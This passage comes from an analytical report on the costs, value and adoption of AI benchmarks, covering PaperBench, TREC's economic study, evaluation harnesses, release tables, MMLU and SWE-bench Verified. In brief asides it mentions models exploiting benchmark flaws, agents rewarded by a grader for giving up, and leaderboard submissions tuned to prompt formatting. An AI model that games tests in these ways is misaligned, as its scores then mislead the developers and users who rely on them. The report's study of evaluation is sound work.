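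PaperBench is expensive both to run and to grade. Each attempt to reproduce a paper used about $400 of calls to OpenAI's o1 model, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading the attempts with a cheaper model, against 8,316 criteria in total, added $66 per paper. For groups that can't afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that checks the code without running it. This version costs less than half as much, but it doesn't test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

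These prices cover a single attempt at each task, which can overstate an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

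Testers can save money by using fewer tasks, but this saves much more on quiz questions than on agent tasks. Hugging Face describes one project that cut MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a broad suite from Stanford, researchers kept nearly the same ranking with a hundredth of the computing or less. The best method for agent benchmarks cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It keeps only tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time, since tasks that almost every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better.

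Most of these prices come from models released in 2024 and 2025. A newer model might do the same tasks more cheaply, but testers have moved on to longer tasks. Measuring the best models now means running hours-long expert tasks many times, according to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book.

### Upkeep

Benchmarks need continued maintenance because it is common for websites to change, graders to turn out to be wrong and models to outgrow the tasks. Daniel and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in describing a benchmark as something built once and measured forever. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's maintainers, for example, removed one scaffold in December 2025 after discovering that it leaked data. Later they ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, with a better scaffold, corrected some grading errors by hand and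 declared the benchmark solved. The team has now paused adding new models, according to a notice on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website, and is working on measuring reliability instead.

Such work is hard to fund because it produces no new benchmark to announce. Daniel and colleagues are setting up a shared hub for Latin American benchmarks, and their open questions include who will maintain the tests, how often to run them and who will pay for the computing.

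### Small next to training, large for everyone else

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. Even at the lower figure, one PaperBench evaluation costs about 0.02% as much as training, and eight repeats about 0.15%. Spending $1 million to build a new suite would add only 1% to 2% to the developer's training costs.

Evaluation costs more relative to training when a developer tests a model throughout training. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, includes 154 saved versions of each, so tracking how their abilities developed means testing 2,464 versions. For small models, that can cost more than training them. With The Well, a collection of physics and biology simulations, evaluating a new model design costs more than training it once, because a researcher has to train it 80 times, at 12 hours each, on different datasets and settings.

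Independent testers have no training budget that makes evaluation look cheap by comparison. Running six models three times each on PaperBench costs more than $150,000, which few university groups could spend on one comparison. If only developers can afford careful tests, outsiders have to take more of the developers' results on trust.

### The one programme with a price on its benefits

A suite's value is harder to estimate than its cost, and few people have tried. The main exception is a study of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly programme of tests for search software that NIST started in 1992. Before then, researchers had tested their systems on collections of at most about 12,000 documents, and each group measured success in its own way. NIST supplied about 750,000 documents, a set of queries and a list of which documents were relevant to each query. Nobody could read every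 document for every query, so the organisers used the competing systems' results to decide which documents people should check for relevance, as NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations* explains.

NIST hired the research institute RTI International in 2008 to estimate the programme's economic return. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, first considered asking researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them. Many couldn't say, because without TREC they would have done different research. The team instead used *contingent valuation*, asking people what TREC was worth to them. Economists developed this survey method for things without a market price, such as clean air.

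The survey worked as a bidding game. Each respondent saw an amount *Y* and answered whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to their organisation's research:

*Y* = (*M* + *N* × *R* × *V* × *P*) × *X*

*M* is the yearly membership fee for a consortium that supplies language data, about $20,000 for universities and $200,000 for companies. *N* is the number of staff working on search research, and *R* is the share of them whose work the respondent knew. *V* is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000. *X* is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. *P* is a percentage that started at 50% and changed with each answer.

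For a company with ten researchers, all known to the respondent, that had used TREC for five years, the opening bid would be ($200,000 + 10 × $146,000 × 0.5) × 5, or about $4.7 million. A "yes" would raise *P* to 70% and the next bid to $6.1 million, while a "no" would lower them to 25% and $2.8 million. The bidding continued until the answer changed, and respondents who reached either end of the scale could name their own figure.

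The study used answers only from the 93 respondents, out of 404, who said they worked for American organisations. The "extrapolated" column below adds benefits for organisations that didn't respond, assuming they gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did.

| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents only | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
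| Total costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |

If the respondents judged TREC's value correctly, each dollar spent on it returned between $3.35 and $5.07 after discounting. Discounting reduces later amounts because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years.

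There are good reasons to think Rowe and colleagues overstated it. They recruited respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list, and 91 of the 93 Americans had used its test collections. The opening bid can also influence the final answer, as they acknowledge. They assumed that no similar programme would have existed without NIST, although another agency might eventually have started one. They counted participants' fees and travel as costs but not their working time, arguing that participants would have spent it on research anyway.

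The study also left out the time saved by faster web search, a possibly much larger benefit. Respondents estimated that web search engines found information 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. If these estimates are right, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues kept the figure out of their ratio because it rests on guesses, and because people with worse search engines would probably have searched less. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but thought it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those companies used.

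The study is decent evidence that TREC was worth its cost. Even without counting benefits to non-respondents or the public, the programme would have lost money only if respondents had overstated its value more than threefold. The exact ratio is much less certain, and it may not apply to today's AI benchmarks, which often have only a year or two to recover their cost before models saturate them.

Most of TREC's cost also came after the first release. NIST and its partners spent about $750,000 in 1991, before the first workshop, and had spent $29 million by the end of 2009, so paying for the first collection alone would have covered less than 3% of the total. The later spending was more than maintenance, because it paid for new test collections as well as for judging entries and holding workshops.

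### Does choosing the test now matter more than training?

Shunyu Yao argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that evaluation is becoming more important than training. Yao, then an OpenAI researcher who had led the work on τ-bench, divides the history of AI into two halves. In the first, researchers earned credit mostly for new methods. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark it used has about 1,300.

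Yao thinks this made sense while new methods were hard to find and tasks were easy to define. But the field now has a general recipe, which is to train a large model on text and then use reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to teach it to reason and act. A researcher's special method might improve results on a task by 5%, and the next general model might then improve them by 30%, even though it wasn't built for that task. Harder benchmarks of the usual kind change this only briefly, because models built with the same recipe soon solve them too.

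By April 2025, AI had passed bar exams and won at Go without much visible effect on the economy. Yao calls this the *utility problem* and suspects that the tests are part of the cause. Most benchmarks have an agent work alone from start to finish, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Most also treat tasks as unrelated, so they don't measure whether an agent learns from one task to the next. A human engineer gets better at fixing a codebase as she becomes familiar with it, but an agent typically starts each task from scratch. Yao thinks that new tests without these assumptions would force researchers to invent methods that the current recipe lacks.

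One objection is that a test can't improve a model without training, which is expensive. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars of spending as well as to larger models and clever ideas. Patel also describes a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks for models, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If models need that much practice for each skill, the recipe is less general than Yao suggests, and better training methods could still be very valuable.

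The other main objection is that a flawed benchmark misdirects this effort, because a lab that trains towards it may end up with a model that exploits the flaw. This is a reason to take Yao's conclusion seriously, since the more money labs spend training towards a benchmark, the more a mistake in it costs. It is also a reason not to assume that more benchmarks are better.

Daniel and colleagues give the example of a model trained on European or North American farm images. It won't reliably identify the pests on a Colombian coffee crop, but its answers look plausible, so without a local benchmark nobody notices the errors. A benchmark would reveal them, and would also let a company use software that automatically tries different prompts and workflows and keeps whichever score best, without retraining the model.

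I think these positions are compatible, because measurement and training each become more valuable when the other improves. How much a better test is worth then depends on the decisions people make with it.

### What a better test is worth

Suppose a lab has two training recipes and can use only one for its next model. The true difference between them, in percentage points of tasks solved, is equally likely to favour either recipe and has a standard deviation of *s*. The lab tests a small model trained with each recipe and picks the higher scorer. The measured difference includes a random error with a standard deviation of *t*. Both the true difference and the error follow a normal distribution.

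On average, the measured gap between the two recipes is 0.8√(*s*² + *t*²). Only a fraction of it, *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²), is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives the winner's average true lead over the loser. A lab that chose blindly would pick the winner half the time anyway, so the test adds half of that lead:

expected gain = 0.4 *s*² / √(*s*² + *t*²).

The table shows the result for *s* = 4 points. The number of tasks is based on each recipe solving about 80% of them and the lab comparing only the overall scores.

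| Error *t* (points) | Tasks needed | Chance of picking the better recipe | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 65% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 200 | 75% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 800 | 85% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3,200 | 92% | 1.5 |
| 0 (perfect) | – | 100% | 1.6 |

The first 200 tasks gain the lab 1.1 points, and the next 3,000 add only 0.4. The later tasks add less because halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and because a more precise test mostly keeps the lab from picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal recipes.

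Whether the extra 0.4 points are worth paying for depends on how much a point is worth and how often the lab uses the test. If a point is worth $1 million to the lab, perhaps because gaining one with more computing power would cost that much, the larger test is worth about $420,000 per decision. If the 3,000 extra tasks cost $1,000 each to write, the lab pays $3 million once. Trying both recipes on those tasks, at $20 per run, costs another $120,000 per decision. The lab then nets $300,000 per decision and recovers the $3 million after ten decisions.

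A large developer could reach ten quickly. According to the RLHF Book lecture, developers use benchmark numbers to guide every training decision, from the mix of data to which version of a model to release. A university group for which a point is worth $100,000 would never recover the cost, because the extra runs would cost more than the $42,000 gained from them. The group would do better to compare the recipes task by task, which reduces the error without adding tasks.

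A more precise test helps more when a lab has more recipes to choose from. With ten recipes that vary as much as these two, picking the top scorer gains about 3.1 points over a blind choice if *t* is 4, and 4.2 if *t* is 1. The more precise test adds 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for two recipes, because the highest of ten noisy scores is more likely to be a lucky one than the higher of two.

All of this assumes that the test is fair to both recipes. If it favours one of them by *b* points, perhaps because that recipe's training data happens to resemble the test, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of exp(−*b*² / 2(*s*² + *t*²)). With *t* = 1, a bias of 4 points cuts the gain from 1.5 points to 1.0, which is less than the 1.1 points from a fair test with only 200 tasks. A bias of 8 points cuts it to 0.2. More tasks of the same kind won't help, because they reduce the random error but not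 the bias. With a bias of 8 points, the noisier 200-task test does slightly better, at 0.4 points, because random error sometimes outweighs the bias.

A test can also measure the wrong ability. If the ability it measures correlates at 0.5 with what users need, the gain halves, and 3,200 tasks yield only 0.8 points of real benefit, less than the 1.1 points that a rough 200-task test of the right ability would yield. This supports Yao's emphasis on choosing what to measure. If the correlation is negative, the lab would do better to choose a recipe at random. The original grader for τ-bench's airline tasks, which gave credit for doing nothing on impossible requests, could have had this effect by favouring a recipe that taught agents to give up early.

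### Who pays, and who benefits?

A lab that publishes a good suite gives its rivals the same help with their decisions. Economists expect too little investment in such goods, because whoever pays for them receives only part of the benefit. Rowe and colleagues use this argument to explain why the government had to fund TREC. As an example of how others benefited, they describe Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley who was looking for search techniques in about 1994. He learned of a formula that a retired colleague had published at TREC and used it as the basis of Inktomi, a commercial search engine.

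Keeping a suite private avoids helping rivals, but then each organisation has to pay for its own. Even with public benchmarks, testers pay for much of the same work several times. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping models on overlapping tests, because earlier testers published only a final score. If testers shared their full results, later ones could spend their money on something new.

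Some companies earn money from evaluation while giving part of it away. The largest is Arena, which began as a Berkeley research project in 2023. Visitors to its website compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a free public ranking. Developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how their models perform with these users. Arena launched the paid service in September 2025 and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so the figure is a projection from recent sales and could fall quickly.

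Investors seem to expect growth. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a $3.1 billion valuation, up from $1.7 billion in January, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports. Vals AI raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation after its revenue grew to eight times its 2025 total, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Design Arena, which has about ten employees, raised $7.9 million in August 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports in its profile *Design Arena* that the company's 5.3 million users mainly generate data and that most of the revenue comes from businesses, especially AI developers who buy private evaluations and records of users' preferences.

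An evaluation company can become influential without much outside funding. Sacra considers Artificial Analysis to be Arena's clearest direct competitor for the attention of people choosing a model, yet the job board Simplify lists only $250,000 in funding for Artificial Analysis. That figure may be incomplete, and it doesn't include revenue.

These sums are tiny next to those in model development. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Arena and Vals AI together are worth less than 0.4% of that valuation. Their customers include the developers whose models they rank, which creates a conflict of interest, although a ranking that seemed to be for sale would lose much of its commercial value.

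None of this directly funds the free benchmarks that university groups and volunteers maintain. People who can write good tasks can also sell them for training. Tasks for training an agent have the same parts as tasks for testing one, so developers can hire the same experts for either purpose, and the large budgets are in training. A builder who sells a developer a task for training can't also offer it to that developer as a fair test, because the model will already have trained on it.

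## How does a suite become the one that everyone reports?

Most benchmarks never catch on. A table in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks, only about half of which had results from three or more points in time. A few become *de facto standards*, which most developers report by habit although no rule requires it. Developers report them in the *release table*, the set of scores they publish when they announce a model.

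A suite that becomes standard is usually easy to run and hard for current models at first. Programmers add it to the harnesses that testers already use. A leading lab then reports its score, rivals do the same so that customers can compare their models, and independent indexes and journalists repeat the scores. After a few years, so many models have been scored that a developer who drops the suite loses a useful record of past results. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

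### A hard test that is easy to run

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020, when models had begun to beat people on GLUE, an earlier set of language tests. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from nutrition to international law. Most models at the time scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8% in their own fields, so even the best model had about 46 points to gain before it matched them.

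MMLU also cost very little to use. The grader only has to compare a letter with an answer key, and the licence lets anyone copy and adapt the questions and code. By July 2024, people had downloaded MMLU more than 100 million times. PaperBench costs about $9,500 per evaluation, so it could hardly spread the same way, however good its tasks are.

### Harnesses as channels of adoption

A lab that wants scores on 20 benchmarks would rather run them all from one program than install 20. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, free software from a research group that builds open models, covers more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks, and the user runs it with one command that names a model and a task. Dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally. It also produced the scores for Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models,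 so any benchmark that Hugging Face chose quickly gained a long list of results. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, but the harness is still widely used, according to Future AGI's *lm evaluation harness guide* (2026).

Somebody has to rewrite each benchmark to fit the harness, and this involves choices about prompts and scoring. The harness's developers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) how they choose:

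1. If the people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use that one.
2. Otherwise, use the official code, if it is clear and unambiguous.
3. Otherwise, use whatever the people who evaluate models widely agree on.
4. If there is no such agreement, pick one of the common versions, preferably one from a paper about training a model.

The harness's developers therefore rank model developers' usual methods above even the code that a benchmark's own makers published. Their reasons are practical. They have found it harder to change the habits of people who train models than of people who only test them. Many labs also don't let outsiders use a model in the form they tested, so anyone who wants comparable numbers has to copy the lab's method. Labs try new models first and tend to learn early how best to test them. And many users will follow the big labs whatever a harness does.

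These choices can change a score dramatically. Take the earlier question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere. In the *cloze* format, the model is given only the question, and the harness measures how probable the model makes each possible answer, such as "nitrogen" or "oxygen", as the next words. In the format that MMLU made popular, the model is also given the lettered options, and the harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions in the cloze format and 26.5% in the MMLU format, about the same as guessing. It could answer many of the questions but couldn't handle the lettered layout. If the lettered format had been the norm when the model came out, its makers think they might have decided their training data was bad and wasted many hours of work and computing on the wrong problem.

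*Lessons from the Trenches* links this to the "benchmark lottery", the idea that a field inherits the quirks of whichever tests happen to become popular. Some people tuned the models they submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard to the exact characters that certain versions of the harness placed between parts of a prompt, which could raise a model's rank without making it more capable.

Developers were reporting MMLU scores from inconsistent set-ups, so Stanford's HELM team ran the exam itself with standard prompts and published every prompt and answer. *Position* (2026), which checks how reliable claims of record scores are, used HELM's leaderboard to collect results for 79 models in all 57 MMLU subjects.

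Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a common choice for agent tasks. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because building some of the same features would have taken months. Other government bodies also use Inspect. AISI's *Evals*, the catalogue of what Inspect can run, also lists benchmarks from the registry of Harbor, the framework behind newer versions of Terminal-Bench. A benchmark packaged for one harness can therefore reach the users of another.

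The people who maintain a harness have some influence over which benchmarks spread. According to its *Inspect Evals* page, Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains the collection, accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. That probably keeps out faulty work, but it could also make it harder for an unknown team to get its benchmark to users.

### Why rivals copy a release table

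A benchmark score is more useful when other developers report scores on the same benchmark, because readers can compare them. The second developer to report a score makes one comparison possible, and the eleventh makes ten new ones possible, bringing the total to 55. Each developer that reports a score therefore gives the next one a stronger reason to report its own.

Leaving out a well-known test can also look suspicious. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and kept the result to themselves.

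It is easier to show that developers' release tables overlap than to show why. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) wanted to audit the tests that matter most to developers. They took the tables from five releases (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7), merged different names for the same test and kept the benchmarks that at least two developers had reported. They reason that a test several developers chose independently must be important evidence of ability. But a lab may have added a test only because a rival had, and the tables would overlap in the same way.

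Independent testers add to the effect. Vals AI took up Terminal-Bench partly because developers were reporting it more often. Studies that combine many benchmarks into one scale also need models with results on several of them, so they have little use for a test that few developers report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) favoured highly cited models and left out systems built around special scaffolds, partly because such systems rarely have scores on more than one benchmark.

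### How MMLU outlived its usefulness

If ten rivals report an old test and none reports a better new one, a developer who reports only the new test has no score to compare with theirs. Most labs report both, so old tests stay in release tables next to their replacements.

Old scores are also valuable to researchers. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses results from 64 benchmarks to track what AI services cost after allowing for improvements in quality. It uses a group of linking tests to place models from different years on one scale. One is ARC, a set of school science questions from 2018, with scores for 77 models. Most of the scores on the older linking tests come from the developers, so an outsider would struggle to recreate them today.

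A test loses this advantage once the leading models tie on it, as they did on MMLU in 2024. By the middle of that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all scored about 88%. In June 2024, reviewers who had checked 5,700 of the questions by hand estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contained an error, so small differences near the top meant little. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes MMLU as the dominant general benchmark through 2023 and as saturated since leading models began to score above 90%.

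New versions of MMLU kept its name. MMLU-Pro adds six wrong options to the questions and includes more problems that take several steps to solve, and MMMLU translates the original into other languages. MMLU and both of these versions were among the 11 most popular benchmarks of 2025.

The leading labs now seem to be phasing out the original MMLU. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) still lists MMLU for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, though it may be counting the translated version. By August, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

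### What the releases of 2025 show

If this account is right, release tables should have a lot in common. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) went through the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025 and recorded by hand every benchmark the developers highlighted. They counted a benchmark as highlighted only if it appeared by name, with a result, in a main table or figure, according to the documentation of their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*. They found 231 benchmarks, most of which were highlighted by only one developer.

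| Developers that highlighted the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

(The study gives the first count and the first five shares, and the other figures follow from them.)

Developers highlighted 89 of the benchmarks (38.5%) in only one release each. AIME 2025, the most frequent benchmark, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed, the tenth most frequent in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The percentages of releases fit a total of 94 better than 139, perhaps because Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as one release. No benchmark was reported by everyone. About 17 tests were widely shared, and a much larger number allowed no comparison between developers.

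AIME 2025 fits the usual account only in part. This school mathematics contest has two papers of 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number, so marking is easy. Mathematicians write new questions every year for reasons unrelated to AI, which gives testers fresh material for free. But AIME 2025 became the most popular benchmark within months, without years of old scores behind it, though its format was familiar from earlier contests. It is also very imprecise, since a score of 90% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

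Developers seem more willing than one might expect to adopt new benchmarks despite having scores on older ones. About 72% of the benchmarks in the study were no more than three years old, and 28% came out in 2025 itself.

### Different favourites in China and the West

A simple count of highlights would favour the tests of whichever developer releases the most models. Baack and colleagues therefore ranked benchmarks by a popularity score:

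popularity = √(number of developers × number of releases).

A test that one developer highlights in 25 releases scores √25, or 5. A test that five developers highlight in ten releases between them scores √50, or about 7.1, and ranks higher despite having fewer mentions.

The table ranks some of the leading benchmarks. Anyone can download and run "open-weight" models, while "closed" models run only on their developers' servers.

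| Benchmark | What it contains | Overall | Western developers | Chinese developers | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 11 |
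| MMLU | The original exam | 10 | 14 | 8 | 35 | 6 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | 11 | 8 | 45 | 8 | 19 |

AIME 2025 ranked only third with both Western and Chinese developers, but it came first overall because the two groups agreed on it more than on any other test. Their other preferences differed a lot. Western developers liked translated exams and questions with images, which Chinese developers rarely highlighted.

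This may have as much to do with openness as with geography. LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro were popular with Chinese developers and for open-weight models, and the Chinese developers in the study release many of their models with open weights. MMLU ranked sixth for open-weight models and first for the few models whose developers also released their training data and code, but 35th for closed ones. Harnesses could be part of the reason. With a harness, anyone who downloads a model can run MMLU on it with a single command, so its developer has good reason to publish a score that users can check.

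### Changing labels and home-made tests

Developers didn't always agree on what a shared test measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that highlighted it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai also listed it under reasoning. xAI called it a test of "Coding" in one release and of "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another, and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". Programming problems do require reasoning, so some of these labels are defensible, but a reader who compares two developers' "reasoning" scores may be looking at results from unrelated tests.

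Companies are also writing more of the tests. Of the people who created the benchmarks in the study, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. In the Western part of the data, industry's share of the new benchmarks was 64.5%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to present their own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

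Baack and colleagues see a trend towards industry, since more than half of the 36 came out in 2025. The data may exaggerate it, because a company can highlight its own benchmark on the day it publishes it, whereas a university group has to wait for a developer to notice its work. Benchmarks less than a year old would therefore lean towards industry even if nothing had changed. A later count of how many academic benchmarks from 2025 reached release tables would show whether the trend is real.

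A developer's own test can be a good one. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, was the eighth most popular benchmark overall and the sixth most popular among Chinese developers, who had no reason to favour OpenAI. The bigger worry is that the developer knows the test well while still training the model, and can decide whether to publish the test after seeing how its model does.

### Marketing, or a field that outgrew its tests?

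Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" that help position a model in the market. The changing labels, the home-made tests and the small overlap between release tables support this view. A developer that picks its own tests can make almost any model look good. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests, and luck decides which of them scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten. If each developer publishes only the tests on which its model leads, each table will show that developer's model ahead on every test.

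Journalists don't always correct for this. Baack and colleagues cite earlier research that found news coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. People who work with models are more wary. *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes having to retest each new open model on a familiar set-up to find out how good it is, because the makers of open models haven't settled on common tests either.

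The other explanation is that models now do too many things for a handful of tests to cover. The study includes models that produce speech, images and video as well as text, and there is no reason to give a speech translator and a coding agent the same test. Some benchmarks, such as Chinese-language exams, matter mainly to developers in one country. New abilities also need new tests. All 12 benchmarks for multi-step planning dated from 2025, and tests of agents made up a growing share of highlights during the year, while the share for maths and coding tests fell.

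Old tests also become saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks and rated the saturation of 29 of them as high or very high, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). If a developer's model and its rivals all score 97% on an old test, the developer has a legitimate reason to report a different one.

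Both explanations are probably true of different tests. The need to cover more abilities can explain much of the long list of rarely used benchmarks, but not why one developer would change the label on the same test from one release to the next. Release announcements don't list the scores that developers measured and then left out, so readers can't tell from them how much selection goes on.

The study has other limits. It covers a single year, so it can't show whether release tables used to have more in common. It also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents that many developers publish alongside an announcement. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias or safety among the 231, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists a bias test, BBQ, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers may well run such tests and report the results where fewer people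 look. A single researcher categorized the benchmarks, although the others reviewed the results. The chart of new benchmarks also mistakenly shows SWE-bench Verified as the most widely adopted new test of 2025, although OpenAI released it in August 2024.

### Do published errors put developers off?

Humanity's Last Exam was the ninth most popular benchmark of 2025. It consists of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from experts and released that January. In July, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in the 2025 releases came after that report. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity.

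The timing fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it. FutureHouse's report came roughly halfway through the exam's first eleven months, and developers highlighted the exam somewhat more often afterwards than before. However, new benchmarks usually gain users during their first year, and this one might have gained even more without the criticism. The known errors also affect only about 5% of the whole exam, because chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the questions and have an error rate of 29%. The total would be higher if the other subjects have similar error rates.

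MMLU is a second example. In 2024, reviewers estimated that a similar share of its questions had errors, but it was still the tenth most popular benchmark in 2025.

Developers have little to gain from being the first to drop a flawed test. A wrong answer in the key lowers the score of every model that gets the question right, so errors may have little effect on how the models rank. The ranking barely changed when auditors repaired the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A lab that drops the test also loses its comparison with every rival that keeps it, and readers may suspect that its model did badly. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in 2026, after publishing its own evidence against the test.

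## How do shared suites lose their value?

SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding test in model release tables for about eighteen months. Then OpenAI, which had helped create it, asked developers to stop reporting it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Both benchmarks had several faults, and auditors have examined them closely enough to show how each fault works.

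### Bug reports with ready-made tests

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released the original SWE-bench in 2023. They took bug reports and other requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Someone had already resolved each one with a *pull request*, a package of code changes and tests. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it was before the change, and writes a *patch*, its own change to the code. The harness then runs two sets of hidden tests, and the patch has to pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the change, and is meant to catch damage to the rest of the program.

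Reusing a project's tests saves a lot of work, but its developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reports that the library ignores an option called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the code issues a warning that the option is deprecated, in the exact words that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

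OpenAI worked with the makers of SWE-bench to remove such tasks. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, and three of them rated each task separately. They scored the clarity of the report and the fairness of the tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer gave a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the report in 38.3%, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new version. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement didn't come only from easier tasks.

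The announcement contained a warning. The tasks came from public code, so models trained on internet text had probably seen them already.

### The first audit: SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding scores back. It ran its o3 model on the tasks 64 times and picked out the 138 that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

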